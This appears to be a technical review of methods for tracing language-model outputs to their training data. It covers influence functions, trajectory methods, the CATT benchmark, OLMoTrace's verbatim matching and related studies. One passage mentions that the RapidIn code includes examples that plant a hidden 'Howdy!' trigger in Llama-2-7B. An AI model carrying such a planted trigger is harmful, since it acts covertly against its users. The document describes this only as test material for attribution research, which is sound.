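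Other results in the benchmark are less favourable. On Llama-3.1-8B, comparing internal representations works as well as comparing scaled gradients and takes less computation. No method did best on all three tasks, and gradient methods were easily misled by style. One of them, LESS, had an average precision of 0.627 when looking for toxic training examples on the 8-billion-parameter model. After Jiao and colleagues added examples in which an assistant refuses a toxic request, this fell to 0.372, because LESS flagged many of the refusals as toxic. WildGuard, a classifier for detecting unsafe text, scored 0.827 before the change and 0.817 after.

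### Errors from ignoring how training happened

An influence function uses only the finished model. Trajectory-based methods follow the training run step by step instead, so they don't need to assume that it reached a minimum. If an example z came up at one step, a standard estimate of how leaving it out would change the final loss on a query is

η ∇L(query)ᵀ × (I − η₁H₁)(I − η₂H₂)… × ∇L(z)

Each bracket corresponds to one later training step, where η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move, and H is the curvature. The brackets replace the inverse curvature and describe how later training shrinks or redirects the example's original effect.

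In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates by repeating training runs with one example left out of one step. They found a large error in the formula, which assumes plain gradient descent, where each step follows the current gradient. Nearly all modern models are trained with AdamW, an optimizer that carries over part of its previous steps and scales the step for each weight separately. When Deng and colleagues rewrote the estimate to follow AdamW, its rank correlation with the true effects rose from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, at the highest learning rate they tried. For Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

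Most of the remaining error comes from treating each training step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps that follow the example. In pretraining, most passages are followed by very many steps, so this is a serious limitation for tracing facts.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) included TrackStar in a similar check. They continued training three models on 512 short Wikipedia sequences, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the measured changes in loss on 64 other sequences.

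| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| AdamW version of the trajectory method | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

All the correlations are positive, so these methods detect real effects in a model with 7 billion parameters. But a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the true ranking, so TrackStar's exact order of passages is not very reliable. Its scores may be lower partly because it discards the size of each gradient, even though a sequence with a large gradient can have a large effect.

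The comparison has limits. Each run had only 16 training steps, which suits trajectory methods, and three of the researchers who ran it had helped develop the AdamW version. Liu and colleagues also ran TrackStar through another group's software and measured the loss on whole sequences rather than the probability of a fact. Following every step of a full pretraining run would also be much harder than storing one compressed gradient per passage.

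### Checking topic scores by making a model forget

If scores for single passages are noisy, averaging them over many passages might help. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied TrackStar to 5.7 million documents from the published training text of OLMo3-7B, an open model. They used an automatic classifier to sort the documents into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and averaged the scores in each category. They did this for four benchmarks: SocialIQA (everyday social situations), ARC-Challenge (science questions), and the social science and STEM parts of MMLU (a large collection of exam questions).

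SocialIQA differed greatly from the other three, with high scores for literature, social life and question-and-answer pages, while the others had their highest scores for documentation. Its top category was customer support pages about literature, at 16 standard deviations above the average category. The same category was about 7 standard deviations below average for the social science questions. It isn't obvious why such pages would help with social reasoning, and a category's label may not describe the feature of the text that matters.

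To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular text. For each topic, they trained one copy of the model to forget the documents with the highest scores for a benchmark, and another copy to forget random documents from the same topic. If the scores are right, forgetting the high-scoring documents should lower accuracy on that benchmark more than forgetting the random ones.

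On SocialIQA, forgetting the high-scoring documents clearly did more damage than forgetting random ones, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The evidence for the STEM questions was weak, since the difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another. There was no significant difference on the social science questions. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the high-scoring documents typically did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones.

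Both copies unlearned documents from the same topic, so the comparison mainly tests whether the scores identify the right documents within a topic. It is a weaker test of the differences between topics, which are the study's main finding. Matlin and colleagues also used slightly different models for the scores and the test, taking the benchmark gradients from a version of OLMo3 finetuned to follow instructions but running the unlearning on the original.

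### Past influence and future training

Developers would like to use these scores to choose what to train a model on next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper by Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), supports that aim but warns against just adding more of the text that had the most influence. A passage that helped earlier may now be redundant, and one that had no effect early on may become useful once the model has learned the prerequisites. The value of new text therefore depends on the model's current state, the other text in the mixture and how much training remains.

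The influence function estimates only the effect of slightly changing the weight of one example. An estimate for this change, for removing a document entirely, or for replacing a large part of the mixture doesn't apply to the other two. Adding up the scores of many documents also doesn't give their effect as a group.

The paper's main example is a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find the training text behind toxic outputs in a small model. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them lowered it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text by a standard measure. Scoring single tokens worked much better, because many high-scoring documents were harmless apart from a few words. Penalizing the high-scoring tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous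 level.

Matlin and colleagues also think unlearning is useful only as a first check. Training on unrelated facts can restore a suppressed ability, and unlearning can damage knowledge close to its target. Neither problem arises when developers train a model on changed text and compare it with one trained on the original text.

They propose using attribution to find general properties of useful text, such as a kind of content or structure, that developers can then look for in new collections without computing more gradients. To be worthwhile, this would have to beat simpler ways of choosing text that use the same total computation, counting the computation used for attribution. The paper reports no experiments, but DATE-LM gives some idea of how well simpler methods do. In one of its tests, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on text chosen by comparing gradients averaged 50.3% on seven benchmarks,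 compared with 49.8% for randomly chosen text. Using a simple classifier that rates how educational a page is gave 50.6% with about a tenth of the computation.

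## The CATT benchmark: which tokens in a training document carry the evidence

It is hard to tell whether an attribution method has found the right passages in a collection like C4, because nobody knows which passages the model learned a given fact from. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by finetuning Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on documents about invented things. They therefore know exactly which documents it could have learned each answer from.

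Their benchmark, CATT (Controlled Attribution Benchmark), also changes one property of the training text at a time. Earlier benchmarks differed in text, questions and task at once, so it is hard to tell why the keyword search BM25 beat gradient methods on some and lost to them on others.

### Two tasks and three controls

In the first task, the model learns made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. Yu and colleagues add new tokens to the model's vocabulary for the functions (f1, f2, etc.) and their answers (v1, v2, etc.). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents, which are 109 to 170 words long and come in seven styles, such as a tutorial or a cheat sheet. A cheat sheet for f7 has a table showing that −91 and 648 both give v7. The test prompt is "The output of f7(67) is", and the correct next token is v7. No document about f7 contains the phrase "the output of"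 or an input between 1 and 100, so the model can't answer by repeating a sentence it has memorized.

The second task teaches rules for sorting objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. Each object has four properties, and only one determines its queue. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch and one without goes to Cedar, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Each document states the rule and lists eight worked cases. The test question is about a valise with a combination of properties that none of the cases had.

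Yu and colleagues vary three things:

- the number of documents that teach each fact, from 1 to 50
- whether the training text includes distractors
- the number of facts, which is 25, 50 or 100

A distractor is a single line such as "The output of g7(23) is v7". It copies the wording of the test prompt and ends with the same answer, but it describes a different function. The benchmark includes one distractor for every document about a fact. The sorting task has none, because each rule uses its own set of property words and a convincing distractor would be hard to write.

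With 50 facts and no distractors, the models answered 89% of the function questions correctly after one document per fact and 100% after five or more. With distractors, accuracy was between 78% and 99%. On the sorting task, it rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with 50. The finetuning also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9% in the three models that Yu and colleagues checked.

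### What document scores miss

The main measure is recall. If 50 documents teach a fact, Yu and colleagues calculate what share of them are among the 50 highest-scoring documents. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. In the table, the first three columns of results are for the function task without distractors, and the last two are averages over different numbers of documents per fact.

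| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | With distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRAK, less compression | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Product of gradients | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

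BM25 does well because the name f7 appears in the test prompt and in every document about f7, but hardly anywhere else. Ordinary facts rarely have such a unique label, so we can't infer much from this score about how BM25 would do on ordinary text. The score does show that the documents contain an obvious link to the question, which the gradient methods miss.

TRAK's recall falls from 0.88 to 0.07 partly because the standard version compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers, recall still falls, but only to 0.51. Yu and colleagues also limit training to about 1,000 steps, so the model reads each document 200 times when there is one per fact and only four times when there are 50. The drop in recall could therefore come from the extra documents, from fewer readings of each, or from both.

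The number of facts usually mattered less, except for EK-FAC. With ten documents per fact, its recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts rose from 50 to 100.

Every gradient method in the table fails on distractors, and independent evidence shows that gradients respond strongly to the form of a text. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote five sets of questions in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and JSON (a format for structured data), and compared the gradients. Gradients from different sets of questions in the same type of format had a similarity of about 0.4, where 1 means identical directions, while those from the same questions in different types of format had a similarity of about zero. This held for models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and from the earliest stages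 of pretraining that they checked. Kim and colleagues computed gradients only for the answers, whereas CATT uses every token in a document, but a distractor with the exact form of the test prompt should gain similarity from its form in the same way.

A high score for a distractor may not always be a mistake. "The output of g7(23) is v7" could teach the model that an answer token follows this wording, and perhaps make v7 in particular more likely. Models trained without distractors answer at least as well, so the model doesn't need them. But recall measures support, so it doesn't count a distractor that does influence the answer.

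### Splitting a document's score into token scores

To see where the scores go wrong, Yu and colleagues split them up by token. A layer of the network applies the same table of weights at every position in the text. The gradient for those weights is therefore a sum with one term for each position, and so is the influence score:

document score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T, where s_t = ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_t

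Here T is the number of tokens in the document, g_t is the part of its gradient that arises at position t, and H is the curvature, as in the influence function. The formula divides by T because the document's loss is an average over its tokens.

Grosse and colleagues introduced this split and warned that s_t isn't the effect of deleting token t, because the gradient at each position carries information from the whole sequence. If the network gathers the content of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop can score highly even though deleting it would change little. The scores are also offset by one place, because the model predicts each token from the position before it. In a document containing "f7 always yields v7", the model predicts v7 at "yields", so some of the update that teaches the answer arises there and "yields" can score highly. Replacing "yields" with "gives" would hardly matter,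 while deleting "f7" would remove the fact.

Liu and colleagues show that a document's score is the sum of its token scores for the plain product of gradients and for EK-FAC, but they say their result doesn't establish this for the other methods in their library.

Yu and colleagues found that a few tokens carry the useful signal, and that averaging scores over the whole document obscures it. They call this dilution. Suppose ten tokens in a 240-token document score 1 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.04. A 12-token distractor with one such token averages 0.08, so it ranks higher despite having a tenth of the evidence. These lengths are close to those in CATT.

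### Why the loss mutes confident tokens

Averaging is only part of the problem. For a token with probability p, Yu and colleagues replace the usual loss of −log p, called cross-entropy, with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). The gradients of the two are

∇(−log p) = −∇p / p

∇(−log(p / (1 − p))) = −∇p / (p(1 − p))

Dividing the first by the second leaves 1 − p, so

cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × negative log-odds gradient

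The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks when the model already predicts a token with confidence. It is 0.5 times the log-odds gradient at p = 0.5, and 0.01 times at p = 0.99. If two tokens with these probabilities have log-odds gradients of the same size, the cross-entropy gradient is fifty times as large for the uncertain one.

Very common facts cause the same problem for TrackStar. Within a single document, this problem lets an unpredictable but irrelevant word outweigh the words that state the fact. In one document about a sorting rule, the names of items scored highest with cross-entropy, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the names of the queues scored highest, and the document ranked 12th.

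TRAK already uses log-odds gradients, but it multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the average probability of its tokens to convert back to cross-entropy. This factor was between 0.007 and 0.009 for the documents about functions, which the models had memorized, and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors. Each distractor therefore got at least 18 times the weight of a document about functions, and TRAK ranked a distractor first for every question. Yu and colleagues discovered the log-odds correction when they removed this factor and the results improved.

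The model trained on cross-entropy, so a score based on that loss estimates what would happen if a document counted slightly more in training. Another training step on a token with a probability of 0.99 would change very little. But someone tracing a fact usually wants to know which documents the model first learned it from, when it was still uncertain. The log-odds score suits that question better, though it no longer estimates the effect of counting a document slightly more under the actual training loss.

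### Changing the loss and keeping the top ten tokens

The second correction is to score a document by the average of its ten highest token scores. Yu and colleagues illustrate both corrections with the product of gradients, using one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact. Recall was 0.01 with the standard score, 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, 0.35 with log-odds alone, and 1.00 with both.

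The averages over all the numbers of documents per fact show which change matters where:

| Task | Method | Standard | Top ten tokens | Log-odds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Product of gradients | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | Product of gradients | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
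| Sorting rules | Product of gradients | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Without distractors, log-odds fixes the function task almost completely even though the score still averages over every token, so irrelevant tokens can't have been the main obstacle there. With distractors, log-odds alone does little, but much of the remaining failure is due to document length. When Yu and colleagues summed the log-odds token scores instead of averaging them, recall rose from 0.05 to 0.85 for the product of gradients and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC. Keeping a fixed number of tokens also removes the advantage of short documents, and it does slightly better than summing.

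TrackStar gained much less from the two corrections when there were distractors. Its recall rose from 0.14 to 0.96 without distractors, but only from 0.03 to 0.13 with them. Yu and colleagues suspect that scaling each gradient to length one gives short documents a large weight, and that choosing the top tokens doesn't remove this effect. They haven't verified this. Their version of TrackStar also leaves out the optimizer correction and query statistics.

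The sorting rules remain difficult, and the best number of tokens to keep is larger for them than for the functions. This is a problem in practice because someone tracing a real fact has no known answers to use when choosing that number.

Averaging influence scores over a network's layers may also hide useful signals. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, used influence scores to find harmful examples in training data to which they had added noise. They ranked the examples separately by each layer's scores, then combined the ranks or counted votes. When they removed the worst 30% of examples and retrained, these methods often gave more accurate models than averaging did.

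### Retraining on real sentences

Yu and colleagues also tested the corrections on FTRACE-TREX, a dataset of real facts and about 1.56 million training examples made from Wikipedia sentences. They finetuned Google's 300-million-parameter mT5-small and chose 50 facts that it had learned from the examples. For each method, they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples, retrained the model eight times, and compared the results with those of models retrained on all the examples, which correctly answered an average of 86% of the 50 questions about these facts. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after the removal.

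| Method | Standard score | Log-odds | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | not available |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Product of gradients | 7 | 22 | 23 |

Log-odds helped all three methods, and TRAK's drop became 4.9 times as large. Choosing the top ten tokens made little difference, perhaps because these examples are short sentences rather than 240-token documents.

The budget of 11,522 is the number of examples that the dataset lists as stating one of the 50 facts. Removing those examples lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing BM25's selection, which included 76% of them, lowered accuracy by 15 points, while removing EK-FAC's best selection, which included 28%, lowered it by 46. These results give stronger evidence than tail-patching does that the passages stating a fact can differ from those a model depends on, because they come from removing the text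 and retraining the model.

Part of the effect comes from text that isn't specific to the 50 facts. Removing the examples chosen with log-odds also lowered scores on other facts of the same type by 8 to 15 points. For questions about where people were born, for instance, some of the top examples may teach the model that a city should fill the blank. Scores on facts of other types changed by at most 4 points.

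So the log-odds correction works beyond invented facts, but the evidence comes from finetuning small models. In CATT, each model learned a single task and gave one-token answers. In longer answers, each token also depends on the ones before it, and in pretraining a fact competes with a vast amount of other text. Computation is another obstacle. Scoring 5,000 CATT documents with EK-FAC and two simpler methods, under both losses and including token scores, took about 39 hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor.

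### Other methods that score tokens

Like TrackStar, the earlier method RapidIn searches stored, compressed gradients. Lin, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models*, compress each gradient more than 200,000-fold. Tracing a new output then takes minutes, a speed-up of more than 6,000 times. Huawei Lin's code repository, *RapidIn*, includes an example with Llama-2-7B, 52,000 ordinary instructions and 5,000 examples that plant a hidden trigger involving the word "Howdy!". The stored gradients take up about 8 gigabytes.

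RapidIn can also calculate influence token by token, but Yu and colleagues say that earlier work of this kind used token scores to visualize influence, whereas theirs uses the scores to rank documents. Faster searching doesn't restore a signal that the loss has weakened, and TRAK's results in CATT suggest that heavy compression can also remove some of that signal.

*IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), the study of toxic training text, divides the score differently. It uses the gradient of each token's own loss, so a token's score describes the effect of learning to predict that token, not the part of the update that arises at its position. It also subtracts each token's influence on harmless outputs, because punctuation and words like "the" otherwise score highly for everything. Taking the top tokens worked poorly, and it was better to start with the documents that had many high-scoring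 tokens and include the tokens on either side of each one. A rule that looks at only ten tokens can't take into account how many others also score highly.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual calculation. They start from a text that the model has generated and take four steps:

1. Train one copy of the model for ten small steps to make the text more likely.
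2. Train another copy for ten small steps to make it less likely.
3. Measure the loss of every training passage under both copies.
4. Rank the passages by the absolute difference between the two losses.

The idea is that if training on a passage would change the output, training on the output should change the passage. For small steps, this follows from the influence function. The difference between the two losses is roughly proportional to

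∇L(passage)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(output)

where F is an approximation to the curvature that has one value per weight. Swapping the passage and the output leaves this product unchanged. The method, called DABGO, never has to compute a gradient for each passage. But it has to run the whole training text through both copies for every output, whereas TrackStar and RapidIn can reuse their stored gradients.

DABGO scores a single token by the difference in its log-probability between the two copies. When a small model trained on Wikipedia described ancient Rome as "centered on the city of Rome", the top-ranked passage contained the same phrase, and the words in that phrase had the highest token scores. These scores have the same weakness as cross-entropy. A small change in a token's log-odds changes its log-probability by only (1 − p) times as much, so a token the model already predicts confidently gets a very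 small score.

Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on novels and other books from Project Gutenberg. Their main test, like tail-patching, trains the model for one step on each method's top passages, but it counts both increases and decreases in the output's probability. With ten Wikipedia passages, the average change was 78% for DABGO, 57% for BM25, and 9% for both TrackStar and random passages. With a single passage, BM25 did better than DABGO, with a change of 159% compared with 134%. They also retrained the Gutenberg model without each method's top passages, though for only four outputs, and removing DABGO's passages raised the loss on those outputs the most.

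Neither group tested the other's method, and results from one kind of method may not hold for another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods on seven finetuned models and found that methods of the same type are partly interchangeable, while different types measure notions of influence that only partly overlap.

Berdoz and colleagues also say they haven't shown that the highlighted tokens caused the output. The phrase about Rome may stand out only because the output repeats it. To find out whether it mattered, someone would have to change those words in the training text and retrain the model.

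## OLMoTrace: finding verbatim matches between outputs and training text

Looking for wording that an output shares with training text is a way to connect the two with much less computation. OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), highlights phrases in a model's response that appear word for word in its training text and shows documents that contain them. It can search the entire training text because it doesn't compute gradients or run the model again.

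Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace* how the tool works for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model whose training text has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, nearly 30 times as many tokens as TrackStar searched. They timed the tool on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens. On a machine with no graphics processor, it took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the matches and retrieve the documents.

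### From a response to a list of documents

OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. Find every maximal span, which is a run of tokens that occurs verbatim in the training text and isn't part of a longer run that also does. A span can't begin or end in the middle of a word, or continue past a full stop or line break.
2. Keep the rarest spans, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten snippets containing each span, chosen at random if there are more.
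4. Merge overlapping spans into one highlight, and merge snippets that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with the keyword search BM25, using the prompt and the response as the query.

OLMoTrace measures a span's rarity by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training text. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the text give a product of one in a million. Two tokens that each make up one in a million give a product of one in a trillion, so OLMoTrace keeps the shorter span over the longer one. Liu, Blanton and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans. Switching to the rarest spans raised the share of relevant documents among those ranked first from 57% to 64%.

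In the final version, GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked documents and 55% of the top five to be relevant. "Relevant" here means on the right topic, so a page about the side effects of breast cancer treatment would count as relevant to an answer about breast cancer symptoms, even if it supported nothing in the answer.

The merging in step 4 can also mislead readers, because a highlighted phrase may not appear in full in any document. One document may contain the first half and another the second half, with some overlap between them.

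### The suffix array

Reading through 4.6 trillion tokens for every phrase would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses a search engine called infini-gram, which sorts the text in advance. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end, and a suffix array lists all the positions in the alphabetical order of their suffixes. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", the order is:

- cat sat on the mat
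- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, like the two suffixes that begin with "the". A search can therefore start in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeat. For trillions of tokens, this takes about 40 steps.

The same search finds the longest match. Suppose a response contains "the cat ran away". It would fall in the list between "sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the mat". One of these two neighbours must share the longest beginning with it. Here it is the second, so the longest match is "the cat". OLMoTrace runs one such search from each token of the response, many in parallel, and discards any span that lies inside another.

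OLMoTrace's main requirement is storage. According to *Infini-gram* (2024), the index needs 7 bytes per token, which is too much to hold in memory at this scale, so Liu, Blanton and colleagues keep theirs on 40 terabytes of solid-state disks. Each token of a response requires about 960 disk reads, and the disks can handle 80,000 per second, so a 100-token response takes about 1.2 seconds.

### Checking a claim about the Space Needle

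In one published case study, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and OLMoTrace highlighted the phrase. When the user clicks on it, the tool shows only documents that contain those words, in this case ten, the most it retrieves for any span. The user can open a document to read more of the surrounding text and, for most web pages, find the original address. They can then judge whether the source is reliable and whether the words mean the same thing in context. OLMoTrace doesn't check whether the claim is true, so it can also match a false sentence to training text.

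Another case study is harder to interpret. OLMo correctly solved a math competition problem, and one line of its solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared verbatim in the text used for the last stage of training. The model could have memorized that line, or it could have learned the formula from many other examples and written the same line without ever seeing it.

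### Common phrases

A match proves that the words are in the training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. They assume that texts with matching words are likely to be influential, but they don't test this by removing the documents and retraining.

The assumption is weakest for phrases that many people use. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) asked OLMo about vicarious trauma, the distress people can develop from working with trauma victims. According to the response, it can cause symptoms "such as anxiety, depression, burnout" and a changed outlook on life. OLMoTrace's top results for this passage included texts about nicotine and caffeine, perfectionism, and doctors' mental health. Each contained part of the wording, but none of the matching excerpts was about vicarious trauma.

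The programmer Simon Willison had a similar experience with Olmo 3, a later model in the series. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) recounts asking for a conference biography of himself. The model wrongly said that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a page about someone else, and none of the documents it showed was related to him. If the model made up the false claims by combining common patterns, there may be no document that states them.

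Matches can also cluster in less important parts of a response. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B. The model's reasoning contained 86% of the matching tokens, its explanation 12%, and its decision only about 1%. But the decision is presumably much shorter than the rest, so it would contain few matches whatever its source.

### Sources with different wording

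Exact matching misses a source that states the same thing in other words. A page saying that the Space Needle "went up for the 1962 World's Fair" supports OLMo's sentence but doesn't contain it. Small changes also cause problems. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that also occur in many other programs. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's ranking score was 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method's, although it did better on 7-token passages, which rarely contain a changed name.

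*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) makes the search more flexible by allowing words to be replaced with similar ones and minor words to be added or removed. Trying every combination of similar words would take too long, so the program builds candidate phrases one word at a time and drops any partial phrase that never occurs in the text. It searched 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds for 95% of queries.

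SoftMatcha 2 can find test questions that have leaked into training text. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. SoftMatcha 2's flexible search flagged another 36, and a manual check confirmed 29 of these. One test question gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and asks for the larger number. The training text had the same question with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. SoftMatcha 2 compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

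InfiniSearch asks a language model for related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for vicarious trauma, and searches infini-gram for documents that combine them. Ruckdeschel and colleagues split a paragraph of OLMo's answer into eleven claims and retrieved an average of 179 documents for each. They then added OLMoTrace's documents and ranked them all by relevance to the claim. The best OLMoTrace document came 85th on average, about the middle of the list, and never higher than 46th. The test used a single response, and the ranking favours InfiniSearch because it searched for each claim directly. InfiniSearch is also slow, with the first stage of the search typically taking 33 seconds on a collection of only 33 billion tokens, compared with 0.4 seconds for BM25.

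### Verbatim output without a verbatim source

A model may write a long passage that matches a document exactly without having learned it from that document. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by removing such passages from the training data and retraining.

Researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it reproduced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training text and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

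For every such sequence they looked up, they found near-duplicates still in the training text. This is to be expected, given the kind of text that models memorize. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that many of the memorized sequences in OLMo-2-1B were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues then applied a much stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. The retrained model still completed about 1% of the sequences, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model creatively producing the missing text.

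Even when a match is long and exact, deleting every copy of it from the training text can leave the output unchanged. OLMoTrace would still find parts of many near-duplicates, since changing one word in a copied sentence leaves a shorter match on each side of that word.

In a second experiment, the researchers hid the source much better. They made up to 2,000 copies of a recent tweet and replaced about half the tokens in each with random ones. After finetuning on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the tweet verbatim, though exact matching would find only tiny pieces of it in the finetuning text.

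### DataDignity: invented articles and decoys

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a benchmark to test whether a method can find a source without relying on shared wording. It is called FakeWiki and consists of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and things. Language models wrote five short questions about each article and three kinds of variant:

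- a paraphrase, which keeps the facts but changes the wording
- a "retro-generated" document, which hides the five answers in an article about an unrelated topic
- an "anti-document", a decoy that keeps the name, topic and most of the wording but removes or changes the facts needed for the answers

Li and colleagues continued training nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and variants but not the questions. They then asked the models each question directly and in four disguised forms. For each answer, a method ranks all the documents and succeeds if at least one document containing the answer is in the top ten. The anti-documents never count as correct.

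The table shows success rates averaged over the nine models. The first results column shows the best of eleven text searches, chosen separately for each model and question type. SteerFuse combines text similarity with the model's internal activations. ScoringModel is a small network trained to match answers with their sources.

| How the question is asked | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
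|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| With many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly, with little shared wording | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

When the question shares little wording with the source, the best text search's score falls from 55.7% to 12.0%, and the trained network does only slightly better. Some of this drop could come from the models answering indirect questions less well, which would leave less for any method to trace.

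Much of the success on direct questions seems to come from including the question's words in the search. For Llama-3.1-8B, one search that compares meanings succeeded 28.9% of the time when given the question and the answer, but only 3.7% when given the answer alone.

MinHash, the only one of the eleven searches that measures literal word overlap, succeeded at most 0.5% of the time, even on direct questions. But it compares a short answer with a whole article, so even the right article has little overlap with the answer. OLMoTrace looks for individual phrases and might do better, for instance when an answer contains an invented name. Li and colleagues didn't test OLMoTrace or BM25.

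ScoringModel's lead also depends on labeled examples. Before the test on 20% of the articles, it learned from answers to questions about the other 80%, with the correct sources marked. Nobody has such labels for ordinary training text. The benchmark also counts a document as correct if it contains the answer, so it measures whether a document supports the output. Li and colleagues say that a high rank doesn't prove a document caused the output.

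### When to use matching instead of gradient scores

Matching is better for questions about exact wording, such as whether a model has copied a passage or whether a test question has leaked. It can also show that a text is absent from the training data, at least in its exact wording. For example, *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) used OLMoTrace to confirm that 1,000 research papers weren't in a model's pretraining text.

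Anyone can check a match by opening the document, whereas checking a gradient score requires changing the training text and retraining the model. Matching also covers far more text. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) notes that OLMoTrace covers trillions of tokens, while an influence study of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 1 billion. Both methods require access to the training text.

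Gradient scores are more useful for deciding what to remove or change. In Yu and colleagues' retraining test, removing the text selected by the best gradient method lowered accuracy about three times as much as removing the text selected by BM25. Gradients can also be applied to abilities such as social reasoning, which have no particular phrase to search for.

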